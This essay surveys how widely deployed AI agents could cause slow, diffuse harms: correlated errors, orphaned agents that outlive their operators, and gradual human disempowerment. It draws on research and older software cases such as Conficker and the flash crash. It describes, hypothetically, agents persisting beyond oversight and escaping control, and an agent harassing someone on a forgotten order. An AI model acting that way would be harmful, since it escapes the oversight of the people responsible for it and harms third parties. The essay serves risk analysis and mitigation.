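# Slow, Diffuse Harms from Widely Deployed AI Agents and How They Might Be Limited

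## What counts as a slow, diffuse harm from AI agents

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, with little human supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model browse the web, run code, send email or spend money. Companies, public bodies and individuals now use agents for ordinary work such as answering customers, writing software, keeping accounts and booking travel.

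The best-known fears about AI agents concern sudden disasters, but agents doing routine jobs could also cause harms that build up slowly, fall on many people, and are hard to notice, trace or stop. That description covers several different things, which need to be separated before evidence can be used to assess them.

### What makes a system an agent

Researchers do not agree on where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treated the matter as one of degree. On their scale an assistant that books flights is moderately agentic, a system that manages a factory more so, and a hypothetical "CEO-AI" that runs a whole business most of all. Sixteen months later Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025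 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, still found that definitions differed from field to field. For their own criteria they drew partly on an earlier paper, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which names four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification**: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
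- **Directness of impact**: how far its actions change the world with no human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness**: how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning**: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system can do all of this given only the topic. The user saves days of work but loses the chance to decide which papers matter or to see which ones the system left out. Chan and colleagues do not count a factory robot as an agent, even though it may run unattended for months, because its actions affect only the product in front of it.

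These axes suggest why an agent's mistakes might go unseen. If nobody chose the method, people have no particular reason to check it, and the more directly a system acts, the fewer people are in a position to notice something odd. The 2023 paper stresses that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the machine. Those humans are chiefly the operator (the person or organisation that sets an agent running and on whose behalf it acts) and the developer (the company or group that built the model or software it runs on).

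### Diffuse and delayed

The standard definition of a diffuse impact comes from a footnote in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which calls an impact diffuse, "roughly speaking", when it is hard to see in any one case and shows mainly in the total over many. A delayed harm appears long after the actions that caused it. The two often occur together, and the paper discusses them under one heading but gives them different causes. Delay may arise because users give agents long-horizon goals, while diffuseness may come from the widespread use of agents to automate complex processes.

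A harm can be delayed or diffuse without being both. Suppose an agent schedules maintenance for a building and omits a boiler inspection, and the boiler fails three years later. That harm is delayed but not diffuse, because only one boiler is involved and everyone can see that it has failed. A diffuse harm can also be immediate. Chan and colleagues cite evidence in their 2023 paper that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A tenant pays the extra at once, but cannot tell from one lease that an algorithm was involved. The distinction matters in practice because waiting will reveal a delayed harm but not a diffuse one, which someone has to find by comparing many cases.

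The 2024 paper's main example has both properties. A company gives an agent the standing goal of finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, interviews applicants, makes the final decision, and later analyses how well its hires perform. If it undervalues some group of applicants, the company never observes how the rejected ones would have done, so the performance data cover only people the agent already favoured. An agent that learns from those data gets little evidence of its bias, and each year's hires make the skewed pattern look more normal for the company. Chan and colleagues conclude that such a bias could be hard to identify and could become deeply entrenched, and that its worst consequences might be visible only across many companies.

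To illustrate the last point with invented numbers, suppose the agent hires 10% of applicants from one group and 8% from another, although the two are equally able. A company with 200 applicants from each group hires about 20 and 16. Chance alone typically shifts a gap like that by about six hires in either direction, so even a careful personnel department could not detect the bias from so few cases. Across 100 such companies using the same agent, the totals are 2,000 and 1,600, a gap seven times the size that chance would typically produce.

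A diffuse harm can still be large for the person affected. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased filter may lose a great deal. The harm is diffuse because no individual rejection looks different from a fair one.

The hiring agent was a thought experiment in 2024, but two years later the start-up Andon Labs was running shops and cafés with agents in charge. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when one café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it for months, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it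 to search its memory for its own rules, and that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The case was not diffuse, since it involved one worker at one shop, and the error favoured the employee. But it shows an agent managing staff for months while failing to apply a rule it had written. The lapse ended because Andon Labs intervened, which an operator less interested in its agent might not have done.

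### Agents set running and forgotten

In the hiring example, somebody still wants the agent to work. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries instead that people will start agents and then stop thinking about them. He made the case in a 2024 *Atlantic* article and then in a podcast interview, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja (2024), *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*. The interview describes agency as three dials: the freedom to work out the means to a general goal, the ability to act outside a closed test environment, and what Zittrain calls "set-it-and-forget-it". Only the third has no close counterpart among the four axes.

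A service that needs a new payment every month can be reconsidered each time, and the payments can be traced to whoever is responsible. An agent can run without these safeguards. Zittrain points out that people can already reserve an internet domain name for ten years by paying in advance, and could buy ten years of computing in the same way. The agent would then keep running, and "whoever got it started might be long gone". In one of Zittrain's examples, someone with a grudge spends $500 on an agent that harasses a named person wherever that person appears online, then forgets the quarrel while the harassment continues.

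Persistence is different from long-term planning. A program can repeat one crude action every morning, without any planning, for years after its operator loses interest. An orphaned agent is one that still runs, or still has access to accounts and systems, though nobody takes responsibility for it.

Zittrain compares orphaned agents to space junk, which nobody owns and creates more junk when pieces collide. He compares machine-learning models buried inside other products to asbestos, which was useful when installed but very hard to locate once problems emerged. Both analogies support acting early, with remedies such as a cap on the steps an agent may take before a human renews it. They do not show that orphaned agents are common or do much damage, and on those points the interview relies on imagined cases and older software. The worry has lasted, and Zittrain later helped organise a workshop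 on the legal, technical and social problems of increasingly autonomous systems, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents*.

### Does it add up, does it persist, can anyone stop it?

A harm is acute when it is concentrated in one recognisable event. If an agent that manages a household's bills sends the family's savings to a fraudster overnight, the family can see by morning that the money is gone, and they know whom to call. The 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within minutes, was also acute, though far larger.

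Suppose instead that the agent renews every insurance policy at slightly more than the best available price, costing the household an extra £4 a month. Few families would investigate. If a million households use the same agent, the loss comes to £48 million a year. The harm adds up only because the errors go in the same direction. If the agent overpaid and underpaid equally often, most of the total would cancel out, however many households used it. For wide use to produce a large diffuse harm, the cases must therefore share a bias or involve losses that gains elsewhere don't offset.

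Persistence means that an agent or its effects continue when no one wants or supervises them any longer. For example, the householder dies, and the agent keeps renewing the policies with a stored card. There may be little harm to add up in this case, since it involves one estate and a modest sum. The theft of the savings was over in a night, but its consequences lasted longer.

The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop it. Once somebody noticed the overcharging in a million homes, the developer might end it with one software update. The dead householder's agent could run for years because no living person knows that it exists or has the password. There may have been no time to stop the theft of the savings. Even an operator who knows about a fault may hesitate to stop the agent. Chan and colleagues note that stopping an agent can be difficult where it would cause further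 failures or put the user at a competitive disadvantage. The operator may also have to find and stop other agents that the first one started.

### When the effect outlasts the agent

A harm can persist because the agent keeps running, or because the agent has finished but left something behind, such as a false entry in a credit file or a corrupted document that other people still use. Switching off the agent addresses only the first case, so the second needs a different response.

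An experiment from Microsoft Research shows how the second can happen. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for a series of edits, each paired with its reverse. For example, a model had to split a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference measured the damage. The errors were sparse but severe, and they compounded. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content, and the average across all 19 models was half.

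Each edit ran in a fresh, independent session, so mistakes carried over from one edit to the next only through the file.

The result is a limited guide to agents in use. No human checked the work between edits, and developers have since released stronger models. Most of the runs also gave the model no tools, so it was not a full agent. However, Laban and colleagues found that four models did somewhat worse with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. Python programming was a clear exception to the general decay, with almost no loss for 17 of the 19 models.

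### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory, such as the hiring example, can show that a harm is possible and what steps would lead to it, but not how often those steps occur. Precedents from older software show that similar steps have actually occurred. Applying those precedents to AI agents takes a further argument, because a trading program that follows fixed rules does not choose its own methods, as an agent can.

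Experiments can isolate a cause, but short ones can miss slow harms. In the document study, a researcher who stopped after two edits would have judged GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 about equal, since they scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After 20 edits, they scored 48.3 and 64.1.

Counts and surveys measure exposure, meaning how many agents exist, who runs them, and what safeguards their developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behave, so their index can show that a safeguard is missing but not whether its absence led to harm.

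Reported incidents are the most direct proof that a harm has happened, and one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that it never does. But they tend to undercount diffuse harms, because somebody has to notice an incident and connect it to an agent before it is recorded. That is easy with an emptied bank account and unlikely with a loss of £4 a month. A short list of reported diffuse harms therefore doesn't show that they are rare, since the list would also be short if they were common and nobody was comparing the affected accounts.

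## Theoretical reasons why small harms could add up and persist

Since reported incidents undercount diffuse harms, theory can help investigators decide where to look. Four mechanisms could make small harms add up or last. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes. Operators have little reason to prevent harm that falls on strangers. Abandoned agents may accumulate. Organisations may come to depend on agents that they would otherwise stop. None of these mechanisms requires a malicious or unusually clever agent, but each rests on assumptions that could be false.

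### Shared models and correlated errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024, so about one person is rejected everywhere. If all ten employers use the same model, and it judges an applicant the same way every time, 500 people are rejected everywhere. The total number of rejections is 5,000 in both cases.

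Between these extremes, the share of applicants who fail everywhere depends on the number of different models, regardless of the number of employers. If the ten employers use three models between them, 12.5% of applicants (one half cubed) fail everywhere.

Both extremes are unrealistic. Human recruiters' decisions are not really independent, because they read the same CV and often have the same prejudices. Suppose half of the applicants face a 30% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half face 70%. The average is still 50%, but the share rejected by all ten employers rises to 1.4%, even without a shared model. Some of those people are weak candidates whom all ten employers were right to reject. The harm comes from correlated errors, which are harder to measure than correlated decisions. With a shared model, 50% is the upper limit on the share rejected by all ten, because employers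 advertise different jobs and give the model different instructions, and the same model may answer differently on different days.

Errors also add up to a larger total when they are correlated. If 10,000 agents each misjudge a price by about £10, with overpaying and underpaying equally likely, and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel. The total is typically about £1,000, because its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of errors. If every agent makes the same error, the total is £100,000. One can predict a total of this size without knowing beforehand whether the agents will all overpay or all underpay.

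In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think a small number of similar models will likely power many agents, because only well-funded developers can afford to train the best ones. Even rival models may have faults in common, they add, because developers train on overlapping data and sometimes on the output of one another's models. They also acknowledge that new developers had recently matched the leading models at lower cost, which would weaken the concentration. They base their case on the structure of the market and do not measure how often deployed agents go wrong together.

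A developer can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, as with the overcharging insurance agent, but the fault may be harder to find. When employers judge differently, an applicant whom one wrongly rejects may do well at another, and somebody can notice the mistake. That evidence never appears if all the employers use the same model and none of them hires the applicant.

### What interaction between agents adds

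Agents can share a fault without interacting, but when they trade, negotiate or pass work to each other, their interactions can cause further harms. Hammond and colleagues point out that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. Tests of one agent at a time will miss this harm.

They illustrate this with a small experiment on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions after each rewrite. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who compared each version only with the one before might therefore see little wrong.

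The models are old, and some of the loss may come from GPT-3.5 misreading the text rather than from facts missing from it. But Microsoft Research's document-editing test found the same kind of compounding in much newer models.

Agents that adapt to one another can also form feedback loops, in which the group's output becomes part of its input and amplifies a small disturbance. Such agents may change who deals with whom. Hammond and colleagues mention bots that were meant to enliven an online forum but ended up talking to each other and leaving out the human members. That did no harm, but a similar shift could matter in a market if agents came to prefer dealing with other agents over people because agents answer faster and cost less.

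Their report also discusses selection pressure, in which developers and users copy the agents that do well and discard the rest. They worry mainly that competition will favour aggressive or deceptive agents. Diffuse harm would require neither trait, because operators can select only on what they see. They will tend to drop agents with obvious faults and keep agents whose faults harm other people or show up only in aggregate data.

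Later work on systemic risk has added more to the list of possible risks than to the evidence for them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs scenarios to study emergent risks, which arise from interactions between agents and cannot be deduced from any one agent's behaviour. These risks include slow erosion as well as sudden collapse. In one scenario, trading agents in an electricity market drift into tacit collusion.

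In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers, chosen from 1,781, and concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. However, they aimed to describe the literature without judging whether the risks in it are plausible, so their finding is about what academics expect.

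### Costs that fall on outsiders

People usually correct an agent that costs them money. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, gives the example of a prototype that paid too much for eggs, which would make its user trust it less. This correction fails if someone else pays. Economists call such a cost an externality, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines as a cost or benefit to a third party not directly involved in the activity.

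For example, suppose an agent's mistakes cost its operator £200 a year and 25,000 strangers £2 each. Checking the agent's work would cost £2,000 a year and prevent all of these losses, for a combined gain of £48,200. But the operator would have to pay for the checking and would end up £1,800 worse off, and no stranger will pursue a claim for £2.

The example assumes that nobody can make the operator pay, partly for legal reasons, and that the operator's reputation does not suffer. Reputation protects strangers only when someone can trace the harm to its source. Chin notes that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

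The same incentives may affect what people study. According to the Schneier on Security essay, most reports on the risks of agents tell organisations how to protect themselves, because consultancies and cloud companies write them for customers who will pay for protection. The essay assigns the wider risks to governments and finds little sign that governments are discussing them. (Its own scenario, a worldwide breakdown over a few days in 2028, is an acute harm.)

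Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, regard all this as an old problem with known solutions. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. Companies neglected safety because others bore the consequences, and they stopped competing this way when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves.

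Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, although a handful of companies is too few to establish this firmly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the best counterexample, social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, but harms from the algorithms that choose what people see online are extremely hard to attribute. The research remains contested, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Diffuse harms fall into the second group almost by definition. The historical remedy could still work for them, but only after someone had gathered enough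 evidence to show regulators which harms to charge for.

Agents can have diffuse benefits as well as diffuse harms, so an external cost alone is not a reason to give them up. A household that overpays £4 a month for insurance may also save an hour of paperwork. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) proposes judging AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting the costs of accidents, misuse, contagion effects and wider disruption. This is difficult for diffuse harms because nobody is counting the costs, even though the operator can easily count the benefits.

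### The arithmetic of orphaned agents

The number of orphaned agents depends on how fast people abandon them and how fast they stop. Suppose operators abandon *a* agents each month, and a share *r* of the orphaned agents still running stops each month, whatever the reason. If *N* are running, *a* arrive and *rN* leave. The total settles when the two are equal:

*N* = *a* / *r*

As an illustration, if 1,000 agents are abandoned each month and 5% of those still running are removed each month, *N* settles at 20,000. This equals the 1,000 monthly arrivals multiplied by the 20 months an agent survives on average.

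Starting from zero, the number of orphaned agents would reach about 9,200 after one year and take nearly four years to reach 90% of its final level. Someone who counted them in the first year could mistake that low number for the long-run level.

One objection is that many agents will stop without anyone intervening, because they need money, computing power and valid credentials. A bank card expires, a free trial ends, an employer closes a departing employee's account, or a developer retires the model the agent runs on. If these events stop half of all orphaned agents each month, *N* is only 2,000.

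That reply is convincing for the typical agent but less so for the total. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 agents stop at a rate of 50% a month and the other 100 at 1% a month. The 900 contribute 1,800 to the final total and the 100 contribute 10,000, so the longer-lasting group makes up about 85% of the orphaned agents still running. An agent with ten years of prepaid computing, as in Zittrain's example, would belong to this group. So would an agent inside a large company whose running costs go unnoticed in a much larger bill. The lifetime of the most durable agents is therefore a better guide to the size of the problem than the lifetime of a typical one, and expiry dates would make the most difference for these durable agents.

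The formula has other limits. It assumes a steady rate of abandonment, and if that rate keeps rising, the total never levels off. It counts only running agents, but an agent that has stopped for lack of money may leave behind a password that still works. It also doesn't measure harm. A single agent that keeps sending someone threats could do more harm than twenty thousand that waste some electricity checking the weather every morning.

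### Dependence, competition and gradual disempowerment

Some agents will keep running because nobody remembers them, and others because stopping them has become too expensive. A company that replaces its billing staff with an agent can easily switch back in the first week. Two years later the staff have left, nobody else knows the procedure, and tolerating a known fault may seem cheaper than going a month without invoices. Competition makes stopping even harder if a company that pauses its agent to investigate loses customers to one that keeps its agent running.

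The argument assumes that the company has kept no fallback and that its rivals are free to carry on. A regulator could remove the competitive pressure by making everyone pause together, but that would not bring back the lost staff.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from companies to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, and offer two explanations. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever existed without it.

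Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they can earn money to spend by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all cognitive work, the link between work and income weakens.

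Competition pushes companies to automate with less human oversight, since those that insist on strict oversight would probably fall behind. Automation also becomes more necessary once people expect machines to take over a job, because fewer people will train for it and trained workers will become scarce.

States have a reason to attend to their citizens because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with rentier states, which draw much of their income from sources such as oil and so have less need to attend to their citizens. Culture has a similar safeguard, because a set of beliefs that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. Such beliefs might survive if AI systems could spread them without human help.

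Kulveit and colleagues argue that one social system may not correct another, because influence also runs the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixes can also shift the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, which would address the loss of wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

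This process might leave people richer than today but with little say over what happens, or unable to afford land and energy because machines outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might even lead to human extinction. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or malfunctioning, even if each one did exactly what its operator asked.

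It is uncertain whether AI will replace people in nearly all cognitive work. If important jobs remain that only people can do, workers will keep some bargaining power. It is also unclear how far institutions would protect people whom the economy does not need. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many democracies, although those states still rely on other people's labour. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil revenues, but it also taxes its citizens heavily. These cases suggest that people can lose economic importance without losing political power, but they do not show what would happen if nearly everyone lost economic importance at once.

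Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the profit lost to it. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

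The main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has eroded trust and civil rights, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and the divisions created by disinformation make the unrest worse. Governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

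In Kasirzadeh's account, slow harms matter mainly because they remove a society's ability to recover from an acute shock, so the society might notice the damage only when a shock arrives. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can happen without any such shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But most economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic, which weakens the example. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that recognising this complexity helps because it directs attention to monitoring and early warning signs. That is a good reason to collect data, but a hypothesis that allows for so many routes to disaster is hard to refute until someone specifies which signs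 should appear and when.

Earlier predictions about AI are another reason for caution. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, recall early predictions that AI-generated content would bring down democracies. They judged that, by September 2025, such content had proved more or less irrelevant because democratic institutions faced so many other threats. They attribute the error to a habit of inferring a technology's social effects from its properties without studying the trends already under way.

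The agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them have worked together and may share the same mistakes. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both co-wrote the Hammond report, and Kasirzadeh also worked on the review by Uuk and colleagues.

### The normal-technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. A new method must become a product, people must adopt it, and organisations must then rearrange themselves around it. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Caution slows adoption further in the most sensitive fields. Of about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, most still relied on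 decades-old statistical techniques.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies have time to notice slow harms and respond. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old. The share of working hours is also a poor measure of agent use, because an unattended agent doesn't take up anyone's working hours.

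The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six claims of the normal-technology view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Two of these are that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through outside controls alone, without making the systems share human aims. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later restatement of the normal-technology view, acknowledges that many readers accept the view's economics but not its position on safety.

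For diffuse harms, the speed of adoption may matter less than what organisations learn during it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove itself in minor roles before people trust it with important ones. A shopping robot that stole paperclips because it was told to hurry would quickly be withdrawn. This process works well for faults that people can see, but a hiring agent with a slight bias could pass these trials and be given more important work.

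Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that humans can approve every decision an AI system makes. They expect the approver to become a rubber stamp, or the company to lose out to a less careful rival, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two sides disagree about controls that stop short of full approval. Narayanan and Kapoor trust audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions, and predict that market forces will favour these controls because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. This prediction is plausible for errors that cost the operator money, but less reassuring when other people bear the loss.

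Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched discrimination, inequality and loss of social trust among the risks that become most important if AI is a normal technology. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Kasirzadeh's scenario, they note, still relies largely on attackers, whereas they are concerned about the current path of capitalism. Their essay recommended resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, mainly as a defence against catastrophes. In a follow-up guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they conceded that they should have been clearer about its role against diffuse risks.

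### What researchers could look for

If sharing a model makes companies' errors correlated, two companies that use the same model should reject the same applicant more often than two that use different models, after researchers control for qualifications. Model updates offer a cleaner test, because decisions at unrelated companies should shift at the same time when a developer changes the model they share. If each company's own instructions matter more than the model, neither pattern will be strong. If the harm comes from interactions between agents, errors should increase with the number of agents that handle a piece of work, and tests of each agent alone should fail to predict the result.

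The argument that operators neglect harm to outsiders implies that they will fix faults that cost them money sooner than equally simple faults that cost strangers money. This gap should narrow after a regulator or insurer starts charging operators for the harm to strangers. If there was never a gap, reputation or conscience influences operators more than the theory assumes.

The ages of orphaned agents would help show whether they persist. If most stop running without intervention, a survey should find few more than some months old, with many stopping around the dates when payment cards and accounts expire. A large group of very old agents would suggest that a minority can last a long time, even if the total looked small.

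If companies become dependent on an agent, those that have used it for longer should take longer to resume work without it, and should more often leave it running after they learn of a fault. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, society should similarly take longer over time to recover from shocks of similar size.

To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. A falling wage share would not be enough to show disempowerment, since it could have other causes. Kulveit and colleagues differ most clearly from Narayanan and Kapoor over human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of specifying, checking and controlling what AI does,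 while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate such work. Surveys of how people spend their days could show which prediction is right.

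## Evidence from older automated software

Long before language-model agents existed, some automated programs kept running after they were no longer needed, interacted badly with one another, or raised prices. Researchers have studied several of these cases closely enough to identify what ended the harm or to find that nothing did.

### Worms

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it spread through the internet's Unix machines much further than he had intended. In an interview (Zittrain et al.), Zittrain describes it as an early case of setting a program running and forgetting it. The worm was fairly easy to stop because the internet was still small and nearly all the machines on it were run by experts who understood the problem and could fix it.

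In November 2008, security researchers first detected Conficker, a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had just released a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it two months later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traces what happened over the next six years.

Every day, each machine infected with the Conficker worm tried to contact 250 new web addresses to collect instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these addresses to take control, while defenders had to block them all. A coalition, the Conficker Working Group, mostly managed this from early 2009. Two slips in March let the creators update some machines to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and in April they used the worm to sell fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, at $50 to $100 each. The creators later abandoned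 the worm, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the sales.

After the addresses were seized, the worm's creators lost control of it, but it stayed on the machines. Well over 6 million still had it in spring 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*, and nearly a million had it in 2014. In the median country, infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year. This is a little under 4% a month, slightly slower than the 5% used earlier to illustrate how orphaned agents build up. At 37% a year, it takes nearly five years to clear nine machines out of ten.

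Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers find and clean infected machines. Infections fell no faster in those countries than in others. With so few countries to compare, a modest benefit could have been missed, but there was no sign of a large one.

Few of the people who could have removed the worm had much reason to. It no longer did anything that its victims would notice, and helping customers costs internet providers money, so some providers may have decided that removing a neutralised worm was not worth the trouble. Two North American providers that did warn customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

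Automatic repairs didn't reach many of the machines either. Conficker disabled Windows updates and blocked security websites. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn updates off, for fear of losing the software. At the peak, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with low rates, other things being equal. In many countries, infections also declined more slowly than the use of the older Windows versions the worm could attack, so owners of infected machines seem to have upgraded less often than most. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the last infections may have been in forgotten embedded systems.

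The leftover infections mattered because a machine open to one attack is usually open to others. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared addresses day by day, which is still high for two programs that each infected only a small share of internet users.

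### The $23 million textbook

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers were offering new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes checking the page day after day until the pattern became clear:

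- Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
- Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 27% a day. A book that starts at $20 costs 20 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after *n* rounds. It passes $1 million when *n* exceeds ln(50,000) / ln(1.2684), or about 45.5, so the 46th round takes it over. That is less than seven weeks at one round a day, and another 13 rounds would take it past the peak that Eisen recorded.

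Each rule was reasonable by itself. The first seller, profnath, presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than anyone else. Eisen guesses that the second had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a markup. With that markup, prices would have stopped rising only if profnath had undercut the second seller by more than 21%.

The spiral ended when somebody noticed it. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Bordeebook's price was still about 1.27 times profnath's, so its program was apparently running as before, and a change by profnath alone had been enough to stop the spiral.

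Buyers were protected because the price was obviously absurd and cheaper used copies were available. A slower spiral would be harder to notice. If the two multipliers had together raised the price by 0.1% a day, a $20 book would have cost about $29 after a year, and few buyers would have suspected a fault. Competition from other sellers would normally limit such a rise, but not if they all based their prices on one another's.

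### The flash crash and trading halts

A more serious case of programs reacting to one another occurred the year before, in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Share prices were already falling that day, partly because of fears about Greece's finances. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and then fell another 5.49% in five minutes.

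One investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense only if a busier market can absorb more sales. But high-speed traders were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. Unfilled buy orders for a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level by 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

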